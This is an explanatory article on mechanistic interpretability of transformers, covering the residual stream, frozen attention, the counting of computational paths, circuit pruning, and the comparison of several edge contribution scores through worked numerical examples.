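# Counting and pruning the computational paths of a transformer

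## The transformer as a graph of added contributions

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its components take turns adding vectors to a running total, and the prediction is computed from the final total. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to a prediction and where that component's input came from. A computational path is a route followed back from the output, through one component after another, to a token of the prompt. A deep model has far more paths than anyone could inspect, so researchers count them, score the connections that make them up, and discard most of them.

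Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out this view of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They claimed little novelty for the mathematics. They wanted to use it to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two blocks. The attention block carries information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. Each block computes an update to each token's vector and adds it to that vector.

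The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added at that position. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream does no processing itself. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, through which a block in layer 25 can use what a block in layer 3 added without the layers in between having to pass it on. An addition stays in the stream until a later component adds its opposite, and they saw hints that certain components do this.

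Since the unembedding is a single matrix multiplication, it can act on each addition separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) therefore write the logits as a sum of terms, one from the original embedding, one from each attention head and one from each MLP. These terms show which components raised or lowered a given token's score, but they cover only the last step, from each component's output to the logits. If a head in layer 20 raised the score of "Mary", finding where it got information about Mary requires looking inside the head.

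### What one attention head adds

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Most code joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which obscures how separate the heads are. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one piece per head. This gives the same output and shows that each head adds its own vector to the residual stream.

At token position i, a head computes an attention weight for every token j up to and including i. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then passes each of those tokens' vectors through a matrix that training has fixed, multiplies the result by the token's weight, and adds everything up. Write aₕ(i, j) for the weight that head h gives to token j, and Wₕ for the head's matrix. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the update from a whole attention block is

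new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) Wₕ xⱼ

The first term is the unchanged residual stream. Every other term belongs to one head and one source token. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats each of these terms as an independent channel from one token's stream to another's. A head with weight 0.7 on "Mary" and 0.3 on "store" adds 0.7 times the transformed "Mary" vector and 0.3 times the transformed "store" vector.

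The weights come from a different pair of matrices. One turns the vector at position i into a query, the other turns the vector at each position j into a key, and softmax converts the match between the query and each key into a weight. This step is not linear, and because the weights depend on the vectors, the update as a whole is not a linear function of its inputs either.

### Freezing attention and normalisation

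Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem with a thought experiment, frozen attention, in which the model runs twice on the same prompt. The first run records every attention weight, and the second reuses those weights instead of computing new ones. With the weights constant, a head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and sums them, and in a model with attention but no MLPs the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

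Normalisation needs the same treatment. Before a block uses the stream, the model rescales the vector to keep training stable. It usually does this with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is a problem, because the standard deviation depends on the vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that if the standard deviation is treated as a constant, the rest reduces to a matrix and a fixed offset, which neighbouring matrices can absorb. Llama 2 and similar models skip the mean and divide by the root mean square, which can be treated as a constant in the same way. However, each normalisation rescales its input by a different factor, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that go through different sets of layers.

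On the prompt that supplied the recorded numbers, the run with frozen values produces the same logits as the original run. On other inputs the logits differ, because the frozen attention weights no longer match the ones the model would compute.

The larger loss is that a frozen model shows what a head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which builds graphs of this kind for Anthropic's models, illustrates this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In small models the mechanism is well understood. An early head marks each position with the identity of the token before it, so the position of "Sally" carries the information that "Aunt" came just before. A later head at the second "Aunt" attends to the position with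 that mark and copies "Sally" from it. The frozen graph includes the copying but leaves out how the head located "Sally", so it shows only that "Sally" in the prompt contributes to "Sally" in the output, which a reader could guess without the graph.

Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues concentrate on behaviours where attention is not central, and say that in many other cases this omission leaves their graphs "essentially useless". A path read off a frozen graph may therefore be accurate but leave out a step that was essential to the answer.

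### Multiplying out two layers

With attention frozen, the paths fall out of ordinary algebra. Take a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. Let X stand for the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt, and let A₁ be everything the first head does to them: mixing positions according to its frozen weights and multiplying by its matrix. The first layer adds A₁X to X, which is the same as multiplying X by (I + A₁), where I is the identity, the operation that leaves its input alone. The second layer multiplies the result by (I + A₂). Expanding the brackets gives

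(I + A₂)(I + A₁)X = X + A₁X + A₂X + A₂A₁X

Each of the four terms is a path. X stays in the residual stream and goes through no head. A₁X goes through only the first head, and A₂X through only the second. A₂A₁X goes through both, with the second head acting on the first head's output. A path's length counts only the components it goes through, so the lengths here are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the heads multiplied a single number by 0.5 and 0.2, the output would be 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the input, and the paths would contribute 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 times the input. The unembedding applies to each term separately, so the logits split in the same way.

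Elhage and colleagues call the last term a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. If both heads copy from the previous token, the virtual head copies from two tokens back. On a prompt of several tokens, each term splits further by its starting token and any intermediate positions it passes through. Every extra head or layer adds more terms.

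*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) had already derived this structure for any number of layers, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the skip connection as an extra head, numbered zero, that leaves its input unchanged, so a path is a choice of one head per layer. In its formula, the product of the weight matrices along a path is the same for every input, but the product of the attention patterns depends on the input.

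That dependence limits what a single term can mean. When the model runs, the second head receives the sum X + A₁X, never X alone, and computes its attention weights from that sum. Deleting the first head would therefore remove the two terms that contain A₁ and also change A₂.

### Where the MLP breaks the sum

An MLP multiplies the vector at one token position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce its update. Freezing attention does not remove this nonlinear function.

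Suppose a neuron uses the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If one head contributes 3 to the neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Alone, the first contribution would have produced 3 and the second 0, which do not add up to 1, so there is no built-in way to divide the output between the heads. A path from a token through a head and then through the MLP still exists in the graph, because the head's output is part of the MLP's input, but unlike A₂A₁X, it has no term of its own in a sum.

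This affects most of a standard transformer's parameters, since MLPs hold about two thirds of them. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs and called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

One response is to leave the MLP whole. Ferrando and Voita draw it as a single edge and do not divide its output by source. Another is to linearise it. In the example above, the neuron multiplied its input by 1, so one can freeze that factor and credit the heads with 3 and −2, which sum to the neuron's output of 1. These credits are correct for this prompt but can mislead when the activations change. If the first head is removed, the linearised neuron outputs −2, while the real one outputs 0. Ameisen and colleagues instead replace the MLPs with a trained substitute made of learned features, whose effects on one another are linear once attention and normalisation are frozen.

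### Nodes, edges and circuits

This computation can be represented as a graph in which a node is a point where vectors are added or a unit is active, and an edge is one additive connection into a node. In Ferrando and Voita's version, every token position has two nodes per layer, one for its representation after attention and one for its representation after the MLP. Attention edges run to the first node from the same position and all earlier positions in the layer below. An MLP edge runs from the first node to the second, and each node also has an incoming edge from the residual stream. Each node is the sum of the vectors on its incoming edges, and a path is a chain of edges from an input token to the output.

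Other researchers draw the same computation with the components as nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the small open models they study, and between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes when they use individual MLP neurons instead. "Keeping 10% of the nodes" therefore means very different things in the two cases.

Researchers want a small graph because the full one is too large for a person to understand. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs can reach millions of edges even for short prompts. If a few dozen nodes account for most of an answer, a researcher can examine each one, form a hypothesis about how the model produced the answer, and test it. Much of the motivation for this work is safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a widening gap between what models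 can do and what people understand about how they do it, and argue that behavioural tests are not robust to failures such as deception. They also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying models' internals are good enough to close that gap.

Researchers prune a graph by scoring its nodes and edges and removing those with low scores. Calling the remaining subgraph a circuit makes the stronger claim that it carries out a particular behaviour. High scores do not establish this, so researchers usually support the claim by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with a neutral value, such as its average over many prompts. In activation patching, they replace it with the same component's output on a different prompt. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"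 with "Mary". The other prompt might contain three different names, so that no name repeats. If patching one head's output from that prompt into the original run lowers the score of "Mary", the head played some causal part in the answer. The rest of the model, including its attention weights, is normally recomputed after such an intervention, so the measured effect can include influences that a frozen graph leaves out.

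## Counting the paths

The two-layer model with one head per layer had four paths because each layer offered two options, going through the head or staying in the residual stream. In a larger model each layer offers more options, and the number of paths is the product of the number of options at each layer. That number depends on whether a researcher wants to distinguish paths only by their sequence of heads, or also by the MLPs they pass through or the token that each head read from.

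### Heads only

Suppose a model has L layers with H heads in each. At every layer a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer, which makes H + 1 options, so the model has

(H + 1)ᴸ

paths. To count only the paths of length k, first choose which k of the L layers the path uses, then choose one head in each of them. There are C(L, k) ways to make the first choice, where C(L, k) is the binomial coefficient L! / (k! (L − k)!), and Hᵏ ways to make the second. The number of paths of length k is therefore

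C(L, k) Hᵏ

Dong and colleagues derive this formula and compare it with the case without skip connections, where every path must go through one head in each layer. Such a network has Hᴸ paths, all of length L.

GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model that *Skip-Layer Attention* (2024) uses for its experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Without skip connections it would have 12¹², or about 8.9 × 10¹². The skip connections multiply the total by only 2.6, but every path through fewer than 12 heads depends on them.

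This count suits questions about how heads combine, such as which pairs of heads form a virtual attention head. Each path covers the whole prompt, so the number of paths doesn't depend on the prompt's length. In a model without MLPs, the paths are exactly the terms we get by multiplying out the frozen layers.

### Heads and MLPs

In a standard transformer each layer also has an MLP, which a path can go through or skip. That doubles the options at every layer and gives

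(2(H + 1))ᴸ

paths. For GPT-2 small this is 26¹², about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, or 4,096 times the count for heads alone. It is the right count when the nodes of the graph are attention heads and MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani describe as the common choice in circuit research.

Unlike heads-only paths, paths through an MLP have no linear term of their own in the logits. *The Residual Expansion*, a LessWrong post, writes a whole transformer as a sum of paths, but each path is a nonlinear function of its input.

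The count also depends on treating each MLP as one node. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP. If every neuron were its own node, a path would have 3,073 options at each MLP instead of two, and the total would rise to about 10⁵⁵.

### Heads and token positions

To find out which word of the prompt an answer drew on, a researcher has to record a position at every step. Each head on a path carries information from a source token to a target token. The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the source never comes after the target. Skipping a layer or going through an MLP leaves the position unchanged.

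Take a path that goes through k heads and ends at the last of n tokens, where the model makes its prediction. Its positions, in order, satisfy

p₀ ≤ p₁ ≤ … ≤ pₖ = n

The last one is fixed, so k positions remain to be chosen from n, in non-decreasing order and with repeats allowed. There are C(n + k − 1, k) ways to do this. Multiplying by the earlier formula and adding up over all lengths from 0 to L gives

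Σₖ C(L, k) Hᵏ C(n + k − 1, k)

With a single token, the last factor is always 1 and the sum goes back to (H + 1)ᴸ.

For example, with 2 layers, 2 heads per layer and 3 tokens, there is one path of length 0. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 paths of length 1, one for each choice of layer, head and source token. Paths of length 2 use both layers, with 4 choices of heads and 6 choices of positions (1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 2–2, 2–3 and 3–3), so there are 4 × 6 = 24 of them. The total is 1 + 12 + 24 = 37.

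A matrix gives the same answer. Let each row stand for a target position and each column for a source position, and let the entry be the number of ways to get from one to the other in a single layer:

```
3  0  0
2  3  0
2  2  3
```

A token can reach its own position in three ways, through either of the two heads or by skipping the layer. It can reach each later position in two ways, through either head, and it can't reach earlier positions. Squaring the matrix counts the routes through two layers. The bottom row of the square, which belongs to the last token, is 16, 12, 9, for a total of 37 routes.

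The bottom row also shows where the paths start: 16 at the first token, 12 at the second and 9 at the third. Early tokens have more paths because information from them can stop at more positions on the way. Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, prove a version of this for decoder-only transformers, which use a causal mask. They merge everything in a layer into one connection between each pair of positions. The first token then has one path to every position after one layer, m paths to position m after two layers, and m(m + 1)/2 after three. If every final position feeds into the output, the number of paths from the first token grows as nᴹ for a model with M layers and n tokens.

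The imbalance becomes large in deep models. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 100 tokens, about 24% of all the paths that end at the last position start at the first token. Only 33³² of them, less than one in 10³⁰, start at the last token, because its information can only stay at the last position. The model's prediction doesn't necessarily depend mostly on the first token, because a token with many paths may have only a tiny weight on each. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so recording positions divides the head's output into smaller pieces without adding anything to it. The same holds along a whole path, because the weights in each row still sum to 1 when attention patterns are multiplied together, a fact that Dong and colleagues use in their proof.

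### Depth and width

The table gives the counts for GPT-2 small and for Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The last two rows are for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| What a path records | GPT-2 small | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Heads and MLPs | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Heads and positions | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Heads, MLPs and positions | 1.6 × 10³² | 2.8 × 10⁸⁸ |

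A program that listed a billion paths per second would take about six and a half hours to list the paths counted in the first entry for GPT-2 small, and more than a trillion years to list those counted in the entry with positions.

Most of the difference between the two models comes from depth, because the number of layers is the exponent in (H + 1)ᴸ and the number of heads is only part of the base. Doubling either the layers or the heads per layer in GPT-2 small would add 144 heads. Doubling the heads per layer would give 25¹² paths, about 2,600 times as many as it has now. Doubling the layers would give 13²⁴, which is the square of the current number and about 23 trillion times as many.

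For a fixed number of heads, the number of paths depends on how the heads are arranged in layers. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small were in one layer, the model would have 145 paths. If they were in 144 layers of one head each, it would have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

### Paths and edges

The number of edges grows far more slowly than the number of paths. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) draws a two-layer model as a graph with six nodes: the embedding, two attention blocks, two MLPs and the final output layer. Because of the residual stream, every node has an edge from each earlier node. The five nodes after the embedding have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 incoming edges, for a total of 15.

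That graph has 16 paths, because a path can either go through or skip each of the four blocks. At this size, listing the paths is hardly more work than listing the edges. But with L layers, the same kind of graph has (L + 1)(2L + 1) edges and 4ᴸ paths. For 12 layers, that is 325 edges and almost 17 million paths. Splitting the attention blocks into separate heads, as in GPT-2 small, gives 11,611 edges and the 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths in the table.

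Graphs with token positions have more edges, but still few enough for a computer to handle. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search such graphs for small subgraphs that approximate a model's output. They count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for a model that has 32 layers with 32 heads each and processes 100 tokens.

Both numbers can be calculated from the structure of the graph. As in Ferrando and Voita's graph, each token has one node for its embedding and two nodes per layer. In the last layer, only the final token's nodes count, because the prediction comes from there. With 100 tokens and 32 layers, the number of nodes is therefore 100 + 31 × 200 + 2 = 6,302.

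For the edges, start with one head in one of the first 31 layers. It connects the first token to one source, the second to two, and so on up to 100, which makes 5,050 edges. All 32 heads together have 161,600. Each of the 100 tokens also has an MLP edge and two residual edges, one around the attention block and one around the MLP, which brings the layer to 161,900. In the last layer, the final token has 32 × 100 attention edges and three others. The total is

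31 × 161,900 + 3,203 = 5,022,103

Attention accounts for 99.8% of these edges. The graph has the same shape as Llama 2-7B, so it has the same number of paths as in the table, 6.4 × 10⁷⁸ through attention alone and 2.8 × 10⁸⁸ if paths can also go through the MLPs. Doubling the number of layers would roughly double the number of edges, and doubling the prompt length would roughly quadruple it.

So few edges can produce so many paths because the paths share edges. Each head in GPT-2 small lies on 13¹¹ of the heads-only paths, about 1.8 trillion, and removing it removes one in thirteen of those paths. Pruning methods therefore score edges or nodes rather than individual paths. Dong and colleagues compare a transformer with skip connections to an ensemble, a group of smaller networks whose outputs are added together, but note that these networks depend on one another because each head belongs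 to many of them.

### Most paths are long

Imagine picking one of the heads-only paths at random, with every path equally likely. At each layer, H of the H + 1 options go through a head, so the path uses any given layer with probability H/(H + 1). Its length follows a binomial distribution with mean

LH / (H + 1)

For GPT-2 small, the mean path length is 144/13, or about 11.1 out of a maximum of 12. There are 12¹² paths of length 12 and the same number of length 11, which together make up 77% of the total. Another 18% have length 10. There is one path of length 0, 144 of length 1, and 66 × 144 = 9,504 of length 2. About one path in 2.4 billion therefore has length 2 or less, and a computer could easily evaluate all 9,649 of them.

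Recording positions makes long paths a larger share of the total, because each head on a path adds a choice of source token. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 37% of the heads-only paths use every layer. Recording positions on a 100-token prompt raises that share to 78%. MLPs have the opposite effect, because there is one way through an MLP and one way around it, so only half of all paths go through any given MLP. If MLPs count toward a path's length, the mean length in GPT-2 small is 17.1 out of a possible 24.

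These figures count every path equally, whether it adds almost nothing to the logits or decides the answer. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares the expansion of a two-layer model to perturbation theory, in which physicists start from a simple solution and add a series of corrections, usually hoping that the later ones are small enough to ignore. In a transformer, the later corrections are the long paths, and there are so many that together they could matter even if each one were tiny.

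Dong and colleagues argue on other grounds that long paths are less effective, so in an appendix they compare the path-length distributions of GPT-3, T5, BERT, the image model ViT, and two compact versions of BERT, DistilBERT and MobileBERT. GPT-3 has the highest concentration of long paths, while DistilBERT and MobileBERT have some of the most varied distributions. They suggest that models dominated by long paths may be less efficient and less robust. They think it may be no coincidence that the two models designed for efficiency have varied path lengths, and they cite work in which far smaller models performed about as well as GPT-3.

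This is weak evidence, because the distributions depend only on the number of layers and heads and would be the same in an untrained model. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, so its average path skips about one layer. MobileBERT has 24 layers of 4 heads, so its average path skips almost five. DistilBERT fits the suggestion less well, because it has 12 heads per layer, like the standard BERT model, and the average path uses 92% of the layers in both. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT and may be efficient simply because it is smaller.

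## Measuring what each edge contributes

To find out which paths matter, researchers begin by scoring single edges. A node y is the sum of the vectors on its incoming edges,

y = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ

and a contribution score gives each of these vectors a number for how much of y came from it. With positive numbers this would be easy, since 3 is plainly three quarters of 3 + 1. Vectors can point in different directions and cancel, so there is no single correct way to divide up their sum, and researchers have proposed several.

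### Attention weights

The simplest score for an attention edge is its attention weight, aₕ(i, j), which the model has already computed. A head's weights sum to 1, but they don't measure each edge's share of the head's output, because the edge carries the vector aₕ(i, j) Wₕ xⱼ, whose length also depends on the transformed vector Wₕ xⱼ. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.2 on a token whose transformed vector has length 1 adds a vector of length 0.2, which is more than three times as long.

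Such cases are common, because many heads put much of their attention on an "attention sink", a token that carries little meaning and is often the first in the prompt. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examines value vectors, which a head computes from each source token before weighting them. In five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary value vector in the same head. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector could dominate the head's output at many positions. The attention weight alone doesn't show whether a sink's value vector is short or long.

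Residual and MLP edges have no attention weight. Weights from different heads are also not comparable, because a head's weights sum to 1 whether it makes a large update or adds almost nothing.

### The length of the vector

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the whole vector instead:

‖aₕ(i, j) Wₕ xⱼ‖₂

The double bars with a subscript 2 stand for the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that Kobayashi's team found a negative correlation between attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors on frequent tokens, so a large weight on a common word often went with a short vector.

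Every edge carries a vector, so this score works for all of them. Dividing each length by the total over a node's incoming edges turns the lengths into shares. The score doesn't account for direction, so if one edge adds (100, 0) and another adds (−100, 0), both get very high scores although together they add nothing.

Attention sinks show that direction matters in real models too. Because sinks have short value vectors, some researchers had assumed that a head attending to one was inactive. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that these vectors point against those of the other tokens, which their length alone doesn't show. When its experiment shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose steadily, so the vector affects the model's predictions despite being short.

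Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two arguments against the L2 norm. The first is again about direction. Token representations all point roughly the same way, but the vectors on the edges point in much more varied directions, so two edge vectors of equal length can contribute very different amounts to the node. The second is that a few entries of the vectors are disproportionately large, and they can dominate the score because the L2 norm squares each entry.

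### Closeness to the sum

Their alternative measures how close an edge's vector comes to the node it enters. It uses the L1 norm, ‖z‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the entries without squaring them:

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

As before, dividing each edge's score by the total over all incoming edges gives its share. This proximity score is the first stage of ALTI, which then combines the shares from every layer into one score per input token. Ferrando and Voita used only the edge score for their information flow routes.

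*Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) uses the same score on models that generate music. It describes the score as the drop in the node's L1 norm when the edge's vector is removed, leaving y − z. If the norm rises instead, the edge scores zero.

The L1 norm is a sum over entries, so the score can be computed one entry at a time. The score rises by one for every unit the edge moves an entry from zero towards its final value. It falls by one for every unit the edge moves the entry past that value or in the wrong direction.

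### Three scores on one node

Kervadec and colleagues instead use an edge's share of the total L1 norm,

‖z‖₁ / Σₖ ‖zₖ‖₁

on the assumption that an operation's impact is proportional to the size of its update. Another option is to project each vector onto the sum:

(z · y) / (y · y)

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Projection scores can be positive or negative, and they always sum to 1 because the vectors sum to y.

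Suppose a node has three incoming edges, z₁ = (3, 0), z₂ = (0, 2) and z₃ = (−1, 0), which add up to y = (2, 2). The scores are as follows.

| Score | z₁ = (3, 0) | z₂ = (0, 2) | z₃ = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 share | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Proximity | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

For the L1 share, the norms are 3, 2 and 1, out of a total of 6. For proximity, we start from the node's norm, which is 4. Removing z₁ leaves (−1, 2), with norm 3, so z₁ gets a score of 1. Removing z₂ leaves (2, 0), with norm 2, so z₂ gets a score of 2. Removing z₃ leaves (3, 2), with norm 5, so z₃ gets a score of 0 because the norm increases. Dividing each score by their total, 3, gives the shares in the table.

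The longest edge, z₁, ranks first by L1 share and by projection but second by proximity. It pushes the first entry to 3 when the final value is only 2, so its proximity score gains two points for reaching 2 and loses one for the overshoot. The overshoot exists only because z₃ subtracts one unit from the same entry. z₂ is the only edge that contributes to the second entry, so its score has no such deduction.

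The three scores differ only in how they treat the unit that z₁ adds and z₃ removes. The L1 share counts it in favor of both edges. Proximity counts it against z₁ and gives z₃ a score of zero, while projection counts it in favor of z₁ and against z₃. If z₁ and z₃ were merged into a single edge (2, 0), all three scores would give one half each to the merged edge and z₂.

Whether an edge that opposes the sum, such as z₃, can survive pruning depends on the score used. Proximity gives it zero, the same as an edge that carries nothing, so any threshold above zero removes it and the node becomes (3, 2). The L1 share may keep it but can't show that it worked against the others. Projection does show this, but its scores don't behave like shares, since the positive ones here add up to 1.25. Like the L2 norm, projection also lets a few very large entries dominate, because it multiplies each entry of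 z by the matching entry of y.

### Residual connections, normalisation and MLPs

The residual connection is one of the edges into each node, and its score tends to be much larger than the others. An early method called attention rollout doesn't measure it and instead gives it half the weight in every layer. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector each edge carries, including the residual connection. They concluded that in BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, the residual connection and normalisation largely cancel the mixing of information between tokens. Mohebbi and colleagues object that after the first layer, the residual vector already contains information from other tokens. A large residual share may therefore mean only that one layer changed the vector little.

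ALTI adds the residual vector to the vectors the heads carry from a token to itself and scores the sum as one edge. Ferrando and Voita score the residual connection and each head separately, then add up the scores of edges that join the same two tokens. Yu and Xia add the heads' vectors together before scoring them. The order of adding and scoring changes the result whenever heads cancel each other, as with the merged edge.

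How to account for normalisation depends on where a model applies it. BERT normalises after each addition, so ALTI passes every edge's vector through the linearised normalisation before comparing it with the node. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all these vectors by the same factor, so it has little effect on their shares. Because the learned shift and the attention block's bias don't come from any token, the edge vectors don't quite add up to the node.

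GPT-2 and Llama 2 normalise a token's vector before it enters the attention heads, but the residual connection bypasses this step. Ferrando and Voita fold the linearised normalisation into the head's matrix. Each source token then has its own scaling factor, so a token with a very long residual vector doesn't automatically send long vectors to other tokens. The vector still keeps its full length on the token's own residual edge.

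In Ferrando and Voita's graph, MLPs generally score higher than attention heads, largely because of how the graph is drawn. At the hundredth token of a prompt, a layer with 32 heads has 3,200 attention edges and one MLP edge. If the attention edges carried identical vectors that added up to an update as long as the MLP's, each vector would be 1/3,200 as long as the MLP's. The MLP edge is also scored against only the residual connection, while each attention edge is scored against the residual connection and all the other attention edges. Splitting the MLP into neurons would spread its update over thousands of edges. An MLP may well do more than any single head, but its higher score isn't enough to show that.

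### Effect on the logit

An edge can supply most of a node and still do nothing for the answer, if no later component uses what it added. Where a component writes straight to the final node, a researcher can measure its effect on a token's logit instead. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, does this for every MLP neuron and every attention channel, meaning one entry of one head's value vector. Each of these components adds a fixed vector c multiplied by an activation a, so its effect on the logit is

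a (c · r)

where r is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the token in question. To get r, Oskin takes the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, subtracts the average over the vocabulary, multiplies by the final normalisation's learned scale and divides by the norm of the final residual stream.

These scores can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to the components' joint effect. The number of components that make up 90% of a prediction therefore depends on what the 90% refers to. If five components contribute 10, 10, 10, −10 and −10, the net effect is 10, and one component is enough to reach 90% of it. Reaching 90% of the positive contributions takes three components, and reaching 90% of the absolute total takes all five.

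These counts differ greatly in a real model. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 such components, and examined 115 predictions. The median count was 53 components by the net effect, 11,974 by the positive contributions and 23,971 by the absolute total. Oskin considers the net count the right one and regards most of the contributions that cancel as the model's internal housekeeping. The five-component example shows a risk in using the net count, which is one there even though three components contribute equally toward the answer.

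Removing components gives some support for keeping the sign of their scores. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the highest signed scores, the target token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in the other logits. For the 16 components with the largest absolute scores, the ratio was 2.9, because that ranking also includes components that lower the target logit. The size of the scores was less reliable. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the target logit by only 42% to 50% of what their scores predicted, because the remaining components computed something different after the removal.

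The direct effect on the logit misses components that act through later ones. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) gives the example of a head that writes little to the output but shapes the queries or keys of the later head that contributes most to it. Its edge scores treat a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs, whereas a frozen graph has edges only for the values. For the keys, for example, the method finds the direction in the residual stream that carries the task's information to that head, then computes what fraction of the signal each earlier component supplied. The fractions sum to 1 for each kind of input, as projection scores do, but they are computed by projecting onto a direction chosen for the task instead of onto the node's own sum.

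Gradient methods follow an edge's effect through all the later layers to the output, so they estimate its influence rather than its contribution to the next node. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two of these methods, integrated gradients and conductance, which both score every number an edge carries and add up the scores.

### Removing a token's value vector

All the contribution scores so far take the vectors as they are and divide up their sum. Mohebbi and colleagues instead remove something and let the layer recompute. To find out how much token j contributes to token i, their method, Value Zeroing, sets token j's value vector to zero in every head. It then runs the rest of the layer and compares token i's new output with the original one:

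1 − cos(output without j, original output)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the score is 0 if removing the value vector doesn't change the output's direction.

Value Zeroing leaves token j in the layer's input, because deleting it would also change its key and redistribute the attention weights. It also leaves the residual connection in place so that this edge doesn't dominate the scores. Its main advantage is that it makes the comparison after the MLP, so the scores include the MLP's nonlinear response. But it needs a separate computation for every source token, and it gives one score per pair of tokens without breaking that score down by head.

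Suppose the three vectors in the earlier example came from three different tokens and nothing followed the addition. Removing z₁ would rotate the node's vector y by about 72 degrees, removing z₂ by about 45 and removing z₃ by about 11. Value Zeroing would give them shares of about 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02. Proximity also compares y with y − z, but it measures how much the norm shrinks, so it ranks z₂ first.

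Mohebbi and colleagues developed the method on encoder models such as BERT, where each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) extends it to decoder models, which generate text, by scoring the position where the model produces the target word.

### Tests on encoder models

ALTI and Value Zeroing both come with tests of whether their scores identify what the model uses. These tests evaluate scores for input tokens rather than edges, so the results also depend on how each method combines scores across layers.

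Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The models classified the sentiment of reviews in three datasets and chose between a singular and a plural verb in a fourth. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the probability of the model's answer after deleting the highest-scoring tokens, averaged over several deletion sizes up to half the text. A larger drop means that the high-scoring tokens had more influence on the answer.

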